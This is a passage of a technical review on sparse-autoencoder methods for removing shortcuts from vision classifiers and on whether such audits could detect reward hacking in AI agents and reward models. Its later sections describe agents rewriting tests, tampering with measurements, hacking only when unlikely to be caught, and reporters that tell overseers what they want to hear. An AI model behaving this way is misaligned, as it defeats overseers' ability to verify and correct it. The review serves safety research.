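Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, present two methods for CLIP and similar models. One of them, DIAL, needs the names of the cues, such as "male" and "female", but no labelled pictures. It uses CLIP to find the pictures that match each name, then looks for features that are stronger in those pictures and whose directions resemble CLIP's representation of the name.

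DIAL+ doesn't need the names either. It first flags pictures for which CLIP's answer looks doubtful, either because the picture is closer to the average of another class or because CLIP gave a different answer for most of the similar pictures. For each flagged picture, it finds the features that would change the answer if set to zero. It treats the features that do this most often as spurious.

Both methods then project out the directions of the selected features, but only from the flagged pictures. This restriction can matter a lot. In one Waterbirds test, worst-group accuracy was 69.2% with it and 51.6% when the method altered every picture. The main results, again as worst-group accuracy in percent, were:

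| Data | Model | Original | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | Larger CLIP | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Celebrity faces | Smaller CLIP | 78.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| Waterbirds | Larger CLIP | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Waterbirds | Smaller CLIP | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| Skin lesions | BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Satellite images | Larger CLIP | 18.1 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 |

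DIAL+ did surprisingly well on faces, on skin lesions, and on Waterbirds with the larger CLIP, considering that it was given no information about the shortcut. With the smaller CLIP, it hardly helped on Waterbirds. The COVID-19 percentages correspond to 13 and 14 correct out of 29, so that gain may come from a single X-ray.

The results depended heavily on the choice of dictionary. Those above come from Matryoshka autoencoders, the nested type that also had the best removal scores in SAEBench. With a different type, BatchTopK, DIAL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 41.5% instead of 68.7%. On the COVID-19 X-rays it was 20.7%, less than half that of the unrepaired model. An auditor with no labels would not have seen that the repair had made the model worse.

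DIAL+ also selects features without regard to their meaning. It removes features that sway predictions on doubtful images, and a genuine but unusual sign of disease could do that too. On these benchmarks, many of the doubtful images are presumably exceptions to a strong shortcut, which favours the method. On an ordinary medical dataset, a doctor would still have to review the listed features before anyone removed them.

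### Penalising reliance during training

Ablation edits a finished model's activations. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead train the model to ignore a concept. Their reliance penalty is an extra term in the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × average of ν²

Here ν measures how much the model's score depends on the concept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simplest choice of ν is the gradient of the score along the concept's direction.

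In the toy X-ray network from the first section, the gradient along the drain's direction is 2, so the penalty is 4λ. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by changing the score's weight on the activation's first number, which encodes the drain, from 2 to 0. The score then no longer depends on the drain, although a probe can still detect the drain in the activation.

Another version multiplies the gradient by the activation's component along the direction. For the X-ray in the example, this component is 3.1, so ν = 6.2. Training can reduce ν by lowering the weight or by shrinking the component. If the earlier layers are free to change, the network may therefore stop representing the drain instead of just ignoring it.

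The researchers saw both outcomes when they trained all layers of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on a fully confounded version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images. Ordinary training reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy, and the penalties raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The original background probe still worked almost perfectly with the plain gradient penalty, but its performance fell towards chance with the multiplied version.

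This experiment requires the shortcut to be known in advance. To find the background's direction, the researchers placed each of 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaged the difference in activations. In a test with the vision model frozen, this direction gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 80% for the direction of a logistic probe trained to detect the background. A direction that detects a cue well isn't necessarily the direction in which activations move when the cue changes.

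When the researchers kept the penalised direction fixed, training moved the background information to a different one, so they recomputed the direction every 100 steps. They also tested LEACE, an existing method that removes a concept from activations so that linear probes can't detect it. After they applied it to an intermediate layer, a newly trained linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.59 there. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. An auditor who checked only that layer with a linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the background information had been removed.

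### Chest drains without a named shortcut

Fel and colleagues then combined the penalty with a dictionary to test whether a language model could identify the shortcut by reading features. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation in the introduction, where nobody has told the auditor about the drain.

They used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Their training set had 1,152 X-rays from different patients, of which 576 showed a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 showed neither. The drain therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The classifier was a single linear layer on top of RAD-DINO, a vision model for X-rays that the researchers left unchanged. The procedure was:

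1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations, allowing 64 to be active at a time.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate the training X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without.
3. Have a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe what each feature highlights and score it from 0 to 10 for how spurious it is.
4. Use the features that score 8 or more to rank 600 X-rays, separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Pair X-rays from the top 40% with X-rays from the bottom 40%, and take the average difference in activations as the first direction to penalise.
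5. Add further directions that capture the main ways in which the pairs differ from one another, and train the classifier with a penalty on all of them.

Step 2 can't distinguish the drain from the disease, because both separate the training X-rays perfectly. That distinction depends entirely on the language model's judgement in step 3, as it depended on the human reader's judgement in SHIFT.

The researchers tried two sets of instructions. Under the first, Claude scored features on whether they marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and it gave 24 a high score. Under the second, it scored them on whether they marked spurious cues in general, and it gave 38 a high score. These included several drain features, as well as features for heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black border around it.

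Ordinary training reached 33.3% worst-group accuracy, and training the same linear layer on data balanced between the four groups reached 56.0%. With either set of features, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced classifier's accuracy. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains enter from different sides and at different angles, or because the general list covered several shortcuts at once.

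The claim that the penalty can outperform balanced training rests on very few patients. The test set had 25 patients per group, so 56% is 14 patients, with a sampling error of about plus or minus 19 points. Even the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is only about six patients. The results are averages over three training runs, but all three used the same test patients. The safer conclusion is that the penalised classifiers did about as well as the balanced one.

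Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in every group, so even the repaired classifier was not much use for the patients it classified least accurately.

The procedure also used drain labels in two ways. The researchers needed them to calculate worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which they used to choose the penalty's strength and the number of directions. They then used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays in step 4, with 150 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. Claude never saw those labels, but the balancing guaranteed that half of the sick patients had no drain and half of the healthy patients had one. If every sick patient had had a drain, ranking the sick patients could not have separated X-rays with drains from those without. A developer with 300 such counterexamples could have trained on them instead.

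It is also unclear how much Claude had to discover on its own, because chest drains are the standard example of a shortcut in this task and the general instructions mentioned medical equipment.

Still, one encouraging result doesn't depend on 25 patients. The researchers computed the drain's true direction from labelled X-rays and measured how much of it lay within the directions derived from Claude's features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.98 for both sets of instructions, compared with about 0.1 expected from eight random directions. The balanced X-rays must have helped here too, but Claude evidently picked features that tracked the drain, even though it had no drain labels and the list also contained features of the disease.

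### Cues that a network represents but does not use

Ahsan, Joseph and their colleagues used rules that select features based on their response to a cue. These rules would mislead an auditor if networks often represented cues they didn't rely on.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) created a test with a known answer by training one skin-cancer classifier on ordinary pictures and another on pictures in which 40% of the melanomas had an artificial microscope lens pasted in. They then showed both networks pictures with the lens. The early layers of both networks represented the lens, as expected, since it was visible in the pictures. This representation largely disappeared a few layers before the output in the clean network but persisted up to the prediction in the other. An early-layer dictionary could well contain a lens feature for either network, and one could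 not tell from its label which network had the problem.

A probe can wrongly suggest that a network represents a cue if the cue and the diagnosis are correlated in the audit pictures. For example, if the audit uses 100 melanomas, 90 of them with a lens, and 100 harmless moles without one, a probe on a network that represents only melanoma could still predict the lens correctly for 190 of the 200 pictures. Rane and colleagues found this kind of error in a network trained only on pictures without a lens. As they strengthened the correlation in the audit data, a linear probe attributed to the lens up to 12% of the total importance of all the concepts they tested.

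Their own method, ICON, attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers. ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the diagnosis and all the other concepts. When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the one with the stronger contribution. It also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains. If that amount is large, the auditor's list may be missing a concept.

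In a simulation where the researchers knew the true importance of each concept, ICON misassigned about 22% of the total importance in the layer before the output, compared with 39% for the best competing method. ICON needs labels for every concept it tests, so it can check a suspected shortcut but can't identify a new one. A feature dictionary might suggest shortcuts to check, but none of these studies combined the two methods.

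Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Representation Is Not Reliance*. They used automated concept discovery to find shortcut patterns in a network trained on biased data, then found the same patterns, still easy to separate, in a network trained without the bias. When they restored the bias in the test data, the patterns predicted the label again. A feature's ability to predict the label may therefore reflect the audit data more than the network. The researchers also weakened the shortcut patterns directly, which changed what the network relied on.

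There is a converse problem, in which the obvious trace of a cue is gone but the network still relies on it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took pairs of pictures that were identical except that one lacked the cue. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the picture without it, and measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

withdrawability = (score with the cue − score after replacement) ÷ (score with the cue − score without the cue)

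Suppose a class score is 5 with the cue and 2 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, the withdrawability is 0.9. If replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, the withdrawability is 0.1, because the cue's influence has already spread to activations elsewhere in the image.

In 86–93% of the pairs from Waterbirds and a similar dataset of cars, withdrawability fell to a low level and stayed there. The drop typically happened 57–66% of the way through the network. Replacing activations before that point gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than replacing them after it.

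Wang and Lu did not use a dictionary, but their result matters for audits that do. An auditor might ablate a background feature in a late layer, only on the patches that show the background, and find that the prediction stays the same. The network could still be relying on the background, because the patches that show the bird may already be influenced by the background.

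## Whether success on classifiers should carry over to agents

SHIFT repaired a classifier whose training labels were fully confounded with gender, and the repair used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. Marks, who led that experiment, argued in 2024 that it was a small version of a central problem in supervising AI systems. If that is right, success on classifiers is a reason to expect dictionaries to reveal reward hacking. But Marks also gave a reason to expect failure in the most important case, and agents differ from classifiers in ways that the 2024 argument doesn't cover.

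### Two classifiers that agree on every available example

Marks calls the problem discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Take a task that someone can describe in words, such as telling professors from nurses, and let D be the full range of inputs with their correct labels. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, agree on a part of D called the ambiguous set, Dₐ:

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in Dₐ

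One of the two classifiers does the intended task and is therefore more accurate on D as a whole. The auditor has to work out which one, using inputs from Dₐ and the classifiers' activations. In the biographies, Dₐ consists of male professors and female nurses, and one classifier would use profession while the other would use gender. Both get the same score on Dₐ, so testing their outputs there doesn't help.

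In the hard version of the problem, the auditor has no task data from outside Dₐ, while the relaxed version adds unlabeled inputs from outside Dₐ. Withholding the labels would be artificial for biographies, since anyone who reads about a female professor can see what her job is, but it is realistic for tasks where nobody can tell which answer is right.

SHIFT was applied to only one classifier. Given two, Marks would read the most influential features of each and prefer the classifier with fewer features that seem unrelated to the intended task. Marks expects a single classifier to be harder to judge because there is no sound classifier to compare it with.

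### Approval and good work

Developers want a model to do good work, but they can only reward work that an overseer approves of. The two coincide whenever the overseer judges correctly, just as gender and profession coincided in the training biographies:

| | Biographies | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended cue** | Profession | The work is good |
| **Shortcut** | Gender | The overseer will approve |
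| **Cases where they agree** | Male professors, female nurses | Work that the overseer judges correctly |
| **Cases where they conflict** | Female professors, male nurses | Bad work that looks good, good work that looks bad |

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and the people can see what happened.

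Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when a more capable AI finds a plan that fools the viewer, such as swapping the diamond for a fake. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

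If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters have the same loss. If people make mistakes, the human simulator can reach a lower loss. Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. The human simulator, which predicts the overseer's opinion, can match all 1,000 labels, while a model that reports the truth matches only 980. This is worse than in the biographies, where gender and profession fitted the training labels equally well. More examples labeled by the same overseer wouldn't help, because the overseer would keep making the same mistakes.

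### Truth and what smart people believe

Marks expects SHIFT to break down in this kind of case. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, as far as a very capable model can tell, and another labels them by whether smart humans believe them. Marks thinks researchers could probably train a dictionary and find the features that matter, but would then completely fail to tell which features are suspicious.

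A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would seem to any reader to be active on the same passages. They would differ only on statements that smart humans get wrong, which the reader would presumably get wrong too. So the auditor would have replaced the problem of telling two classifiers apart with the equally hard problem of telling two features apart.

Marks suggests instead identifying features by which other features they depend on and affect. For example, a feature for human belief might depend on features about people and expertise, while a feature for truth might not. A commenter on Marks's post similarly suggested that it would be a warning sign if a feature for how smart the questioner is affected which answer the model gave, rather than just how it phrased the answer. These ideas are reasonable, but Marks described the team's own first catalogue of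 such connections as slapdash.

There is some evidence that models represent belief and truth separately. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied language models playing historical characters. They collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as Darwin's contemporaries' view that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The direction in the activations that separated these two groups had a cosine of −0.003 with the direction that separated true statements from false ones. A cosine of 1 would mean that the directions were the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. (Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this shows that the directions differ but little more.)

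Fine-tuning a model to speak as these characters also barely changed its representation of truth. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, the characters' false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Similarly, a model that tells people what they already believe might still represent the truth somewhere.

However, Sturgeon and colleagues could find the belief direction only because people now know that the aether doesn't exist. To find the equivalent direction for present-day beliefs, an auditor would need a list of things that smart people are wrong about. The truth direction is also uncertain, since it may instead track how likely or coherent a statement is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) warns that truth in ordinary text correlates with style, topic and frequency, so researchers may find a feature that tracks one of those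 instead.

### Whether the labels relied on outside data

Another commenter questioned whether SHIFT had solved the hard version even for the biographies. Marks and colleagues labelled the features using general text from the Pile, which surely mentions female professors and male nurses. The commenter suspected the labelling worked mostly because of such passages, which would put SHIFT closer to the relaxed version.

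Marks replied that people could have labelled the features about as well using only the confounded biographies. They would have noticed, for example, that a feature was active only on female pronouns. They couldn't have ruled out that the feature responded only to female pronouns referring to nurses, but Marks called this "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". Marks conceded that such alternatives might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

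This is a convincing answer about labelling pronoun features. But SHIFT still seems to need outside data to train the dictionary, because a dictionary trained without it could merge gender and profession into one feature.

The outside data might lead a dictionary to learn separate features for truth and belief, because general text must contain many statements that smart humans wrongly believe. But nobody could pick those statements out, so the auditor still wouldn't know which feature was which.

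### Tampering may be easier to recognise

Marks is more optimistic about measurement tampering, in which a system interferes with the measurements people use to judge it. Examples are covering the vault's camera and rewriting a program's tests. A classifier that tracks whether the diamond *appears* on camera must always depend on the camera, but Marks argues that one that tracks whether the diamond is really there need not always do so, and that an auditor would therefore only have to recognise features about cameras.

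In practice, the difference may be less clear. A sound classifier probably gets much of its information about the diamond from the camera. An honest coding agent has to read its tests, so a "test file" feature would be active in both honest and cheating agents. The auditor would need a more specific feature, such as one for altering tests so that they pass.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives further reasons to think that tampering is easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general. Failed attempts may leave evidence, and a faked success may differ in structure from a real one. Comparing structure requires measurements with some detail, such as a video, because a single yes or no has none. The paper calls this view quite speculative.

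Experiments with a related method, mechanistic anomaly detection, have had mixed results. The method looks for normal-looking outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports on detectors that use gradients, much as SHIFT does, to estimate what different parts of a model contribute. None consistently beat simpler detectors that looked only at activations. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for the Mistral model used earlier. The researchers had trained both models to behave differently in two kinds of context, and detection worked best when those contexts had very different activations. A hack whose activations closely resemble those of honest work would presumably be hard to detect this way.

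### From one prediction to a policy's behaviour

**Labels and rewards.** SHIFT needs correct labels to rank features. An agent's individual actions have none, and the reward may arrive only after hundreds of actions. But researchers could still rank features by how much they promote the actions in successful runs:

score = average over runs of (reward − average reward) × (feature's effect on the log-probability of the run's actions)

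Suppose one run has a reward of 1 and another has 0, so the average is 0.5. If a feature raises the log-probability of the actions by 0.4 in the successful run and 0.1 in the failed one, its score is (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.075. Reinforcement learning commonly uses the same weighting to update a policy. The weighting is noisy because it credits every action in a successful run, including useless ones, so the auditor would need many runs.

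*IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function that scores whole responses rather than individual actions. A sparse autoencoder then splits each response's score into a sum of feature contributions. This makes the problem look more like classification, although the features describe the reconstructed reward rather than the policy's own computation.

The lack of labels therefore mainly makes hacks harder to find, but it also gives less reason to expect a repair to last. SHIFT could safely retrain its classifier on the confounded labels because profession predicted them perfectly, whereas an agent often gets less reward for honest work than for a hack. If an agent can solve 60% of its programming tasks honestly but pass all of them by rewriting the tests, more training will push it back towards rewriting tests, through whatever features the auditor left in place.

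An auditor can edit a chest drain out of an X-ray and look for features that respond to the change, but a reward hack is something the policy does, and the input may look the same whether or not the policy is about to cheat. This difference weakens the inference from classifiers to agents more than any of the others.

Descriptions of what activates a feature are less useful for agents, because the auditor needs to know what the feature makes the policy do. The strategy may also have no corresponding feature. Language models are trained on plenty of text about cheating, so one might well have a cheating feature that activates when the model rewrites a test. But the network that nudged the pinball table had learned only from playing the game, and nothing suggests that it represented nudging as cheating. A language model could also pick up a habit that earns reward during training without representing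 it as cheating.

A classifier learns from a fixed dataset, but a policy generates its own data, which changes with its behaviour. As the policy improves, it reaches situations absent from the dictionary's training data. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) deals with this by training sparse autoencoders on activations from both a normal version of a model and one fine-tuned to hack. That requires examples of the hack, which an auditor looking for an unknown hack would not have.

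Training can also change the directions themselves. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a large Llama model in a way that caused emergent misalignment, the cosine similarity between its truth directions before and after fine-tuning was only about 0.58. So a feature's label may be out of date by the end of training.

These problems mostly make auditing more work, because a developer can retrain the dictionary and repeat the audit on later versions of the policy. The changing data can also help, because an auditor can run the policy in modified environments, such as one with the test files locked, and get examples that a fixed dataset would not contain. But an audit of an early version gives little assurance about a later one that has learned new strategies.

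Marks and colleagues averaged activations over each biography, which works poorly if the evidence of a hack is confined to a short part of an agent's long run. A feature with a strength of 5 on 20 tokens and 0 elsewhere averages 1 over a 100-token biography but only 0.01 over a 10,000-token run. A forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, describes a similar loss. Features distinguished responses that concealed something from responses that confessed it when the average covered the response alone, but not when it covered the whole conversation.

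Using each feature's highest strength instead of its average avoids dilution but causes more false alarms. If a feature is wrongly active on one token in 100,000, it will flag about 0.1% of 100-token biographies but nearly 10% of 10,000-token runs in which the agent took no shortcut. The auditor can reduce these false alarms by checking shorter stretches and having a person or another model review the flagged ones, so longer runs mainly add work to the audit.

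Marks assumes for the sake of argument that the dictionary captures all the important parts of the model's computation, and admits that this is unrealistic. Leaving out a rare feature barely increases the training loss. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, including a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens with a strength of 5 reduces the average squared error by 5² ÷ 100,000 = 0.00025. Including a feature that is active once in 100 tokens with a strength of 1 reduces it by 0.01, 40 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, it will learn the common one, even if the rare one represents a decision to cheat.

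With a classifier, an auditor can check whether the dictionary misses information by replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and seeing whether the predictions change. The same test is harder to interpret for an agent because small changes accumulate. If the reconstruction gave each token a 1% chance of changing, a 200-token passage would stay the same only 13% of the time, and the rest of the run could then differ. The auditor can instead compare predictions one token at a time along the original run, but a small average difference could still hide a large one at the point that determines whether the policy hacks.

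When a dictionary is missing features, failing to find a suspicious one is weaker evidence that a policy is safe. This problem is worse for agents than for classifiers because hacks can be rare in long runs. Missing features don't cast doubt on a hack that the auditor has found and confirmed.

### Which reward hacks are left for dictionaries

In 2025, Marks proposed as a rule of thumb that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary training methods when a bad behaviour is easy to bring about and easy to detect from a model's outputs. Developers can collect examples of such behaviour, score them and train the model to stop. Marks would save interpretability for cases where people can't judge the behaviour, or can't obtain the data that would separate a good model from a bad one.

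Many familiar reward hacks are easy to detect. Anyone can measure the length of a padded answer, and a log will show that an agent has rewritten its tests. A developer can penalise the padding or lock the test files. Marks's rule leaves these harder cases:

| Reward hack | Why ordinary training struggles | What an auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| The work has flaws that reviewers can't see | Nobody can label the examples correctly | Signs that the policy represents the flaw |
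| The policy hacks only when it is unlikely to be caught | Tests never bring out the hack | Reliance on signs of being tested |
| The hack and honest work coincide on every training task | The reward fits both | Features that are irrelevant to the task |

The last case most resembles the biographies, so the classifier results are most relevant to it. A feature that represents being tested should also be fairly easy to recognise, although the auditor would still have to show that the policy relies on it.

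Flaws that reviewers can't see are harder to catch. A dictionary might reveal such a flaw if the policy represents it, but if the policy has only learned what reviewers like, the auditor again has to distinguish what is true from what humans believe. Marks suggests testing whether a model represents a statement such as "The code I generated above doesn't contain any reward hacks" as false, but notes that in existing tests of this kind, asking the model with a carefully written prompt would have been a very strong alternative.

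Dictionaries are still useful for visible hacks under this rule, because somebody has to notice a hack before training against it. The copyright tags on the horse pictures were visible to everyone for almost a decade. Marks estimates that about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding unanticipated problems. For that purpose, a dictionary only has to help reviewers decide where to look. If a feature suggests that a policy is focusing unusually on a camera, reviewers can examine that camera closely and may find that the policy tampered with it. Ordinary training can then deal with the problem.

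A suspicious feature may not convince anyone when the model's behaviour looks fine. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals needs at least some support from what the model does. This is a serious problem for dictionaries, because they are most needed for the hacks with the least behavioural evidence. Marks suggests that an auditor could edit the activations so that the model no longer represents its situation as a test, then watch whether it misbehaves. If it does, the auditor can show the bad behaviour to people who don't trust feature labels, though they could still object that the edit caused it.

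## Reward models and preference data

Like the X-ray network, a reward model reads an input and returns one number, so the methods from the earlier sections apply almost unchanged. But developers use that number to train a policy, so a shortcut in the reward model gives the policy a way to earn reward without doing good work. An auditor who found the shortcut before training could prevent the policy from learning to exploit it.

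### A feature's share of the score

The last step of a typical reward model multiplies the final activation by a fixed list of weights w and adds a constant. If a dictionary splits that activation into features, the score splits too:

score ≈ constant + f₁(w · v₁) + f₂(w · v₂) + f₃(w · v₃) + …

With v standing for the feature's direction as before, w · v is the feature's weight in the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, points out that an auditor can compute these weights without running the model on any text. A feature has only one weight in a reward model, whereas in a chat model it has a different weight for each of the tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

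Suppose, with invented numbers, that w is (1, −0.5) and that a feature for closing offers of further help has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Its weight is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The reward model compares a short, correct answer with a long, wrong one:

| Feature | Weight | Short, correct answer (strength → contribution) | Long, wrong answer (strength → contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound calculation | 0.8 | 2.0 → 1.6 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
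| Restates the question | 0.3 | 0 → 0 | 3.0 → 0.9 |
| Offers further help | 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 2.0 → 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **1.7** | **2.3** |

The wrong answer scores 0.6 higher than the correct one. Under the usual formula, a gap of g means a person would pick the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−g), which is 65% here. With the offer feature ablated, the correct answer scores 1.6 and the wrong one 1.3.

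A policy can learn to write text unlike anything in the preference data. If it repeated offers of help until the feature for them reached a strength of 20, that feature alone would contribute 10 points. An auditor who ranks features by their average effect on existing answers could therefore miss the ones that matter most later. Features that have large weights and are easy to trigger deserve attention even if they are rare.

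In an early study of an open preference model (another name for a reward model), Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann found features that affected the score and used them to write a bad answer that scored highly. Writing such an answer is a good test of a feature's label because it changes the text instead of the activations. A policy might learn to do what they did by hand, but the study doesn't show that one would discover the same trick in training.

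The multiplication gives a feature's true effect only if the weighted sum is the only step after the dictionary. If the dictionary is earlier in the network, changing a feature can also change what later layers add to the score. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to the score and later layers add 0.5. If removing the component makes the later layers add 1.4 instead, the score falls by only 0.1, from 1.5 to 1.4.

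Nadaf checked how much this matters in two widely used reward models, on about 695 pairs of responses. The library computed each component's direct contribution to the score, then swapped the component's output between the two responses and measured how the score changed. The rankings of components by these two measures had an average correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The components were whole attention and feed-forward blocks, not dictionary features, but the same concern applies to any dictionary in a middle layer. The effects of its features need to be measured by ablation, or at least estimated with gradients, as SHIFT did.

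### A reward model made of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided this problem by building the calculation into the reward model. They trained a dictionary on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, discarded the later layers, and computed the score as a weighted sum of feature strengths. Then they trained the weights and the earlier layers on about 80,000 preference pairs, leaving the dictionary's encoder fixed.

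This model, called SARM, also has no error term for an auditor to miss, because its score depends only on the features. The design didn't reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models rank responses, against 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 72.5 for the best of the other open models compared. The same version scored 68.4 with an untrained encoder of the same size.

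Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety-related prompts and hardly changed for everything else. They did not report any shortcut or train a policy with the model.

However, the published example features include a possible shortcut. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, described the passages that activated one feature as being about communication, privacy and ethics. This feature has one of the larger positive weights in the published list. One of its three example passages fits the description, warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but another is the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

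If the feature mostly responds to sentences like that one, the reward model is rewarding polite endings. Three passages are too few to tell, but an auditor could test this by comparing the scores of the same answers with and without the sentence. An auditor who read only the heading "Ethical considerations" would probably not run this test.

A second feature, labelled "Calculations and programming", has an even larger positive weight, but its description doesn't indicate that the calculations have to be correct.

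### Features that separate preferred from rejected answers

Another way to find important features is to compare the two sides of the preference data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for reward models built on Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The training data was about 102,000 pairs in which one response was usually safer than the other. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 features three-quarters of the way through each network and gave every feature a contrast score:

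s = (total strength in preferred − total strength in rejected) ÷ (sum of the two totals + C)

C, the average of that sum over all features, stops rare features from getting extreme scores. If the totals are 300 and 100 and C is 100, s is 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest contrasts from 1 to 5 for how closely they related to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5.

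They used these features to score each preference pair for how clearly its preferred response was the safer one. To test the scores, they swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. With 5% of the labels swapped, the larger model's accuracy on RewardBench (an earlier version of the same test) was:

| How they chose the pairs | Safety | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
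| No labels swapped | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By the 32 features | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Chat accuracy did not suffer, so the features clearly identified the pairs from which the model learned about safety. A language model reading the pairs was much worse at identifying the safety-relevant ones. For the smaller model, swapping the 5% of labels chosen using GPT-4o-mini's ratings lowered safety accuracy only from 92.3 to 91.9, while swapping the 5% chosen using the features lowered it to 71.8. This is some of the better evidence that a dictionary can add something beyond reading the data, although a stronger language model or a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

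Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger model and from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller one. Some of the low-scoring pairs were mislabelled. In one, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught, and the response labelled as preferred explains how.

But the method also gave a negative score to a pair where a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred response gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses on the grounds that it will not help harm any living being. The human label is right, but the features favoured the refusal, so some of them may track the language of refusal more than safety. A developer who deleted many such pairs could teach the reward model that refusing is always good, which is itself a shortcut.

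Shi and colleagues describe the GPT-4o rating as a way to filter out spurious patterns that separate preferred from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. They were not looking for shortcuts, but an auditor would want to see the features this filter removes. An auditor could look at the features with a high contrast and a low safety rating, though Shi and colleagues do not report what those features were. They retrained reward models but did not train a policy.

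The feature labels could mislead here too. The feature with the strongest contrast had a score of +0.59, which means it was more active in the preferred, safer responses, but GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. The feature may be active in refusals that mention the harm involved. Removing it because of its description might have made the reward model less safe.

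### Working back from the reward model's mistakes

In mathematics, researchers can find errors without relying on anyone's preferences. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a search algorithm uses the scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) found that such models often gave high scores to incorrect steps. One step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5 received a score of 0.973. Such highly scored errors appeared in about half of all failures.

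They trained dictionaries on two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each. Next, they labelled the steps that were wrong but highly scored, and selected features whose average strength in those steps differed significantly from their average in all the others. To cancel a selected feature's influence, they rescored each step with the feature set to every value it normally takes, and averaged the results by how common each value is:

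adjusted score = sum over values of (score with the feature at that value × share of steps with that value)

Suppose a feature is absent from 80% of steps and has a strength of 5 in the other 20%. If a step scores 0.9 with the feature and 0.6 without it, its adjusted score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, whether or not the step originally had the feature.

The search kept four partial solutions at a time. Averaged over three policies and the two reward models, the adjustment raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. It lowered the scores of highly rated wrong steps by about 0.04 on average, while changing random features had almost no effect.

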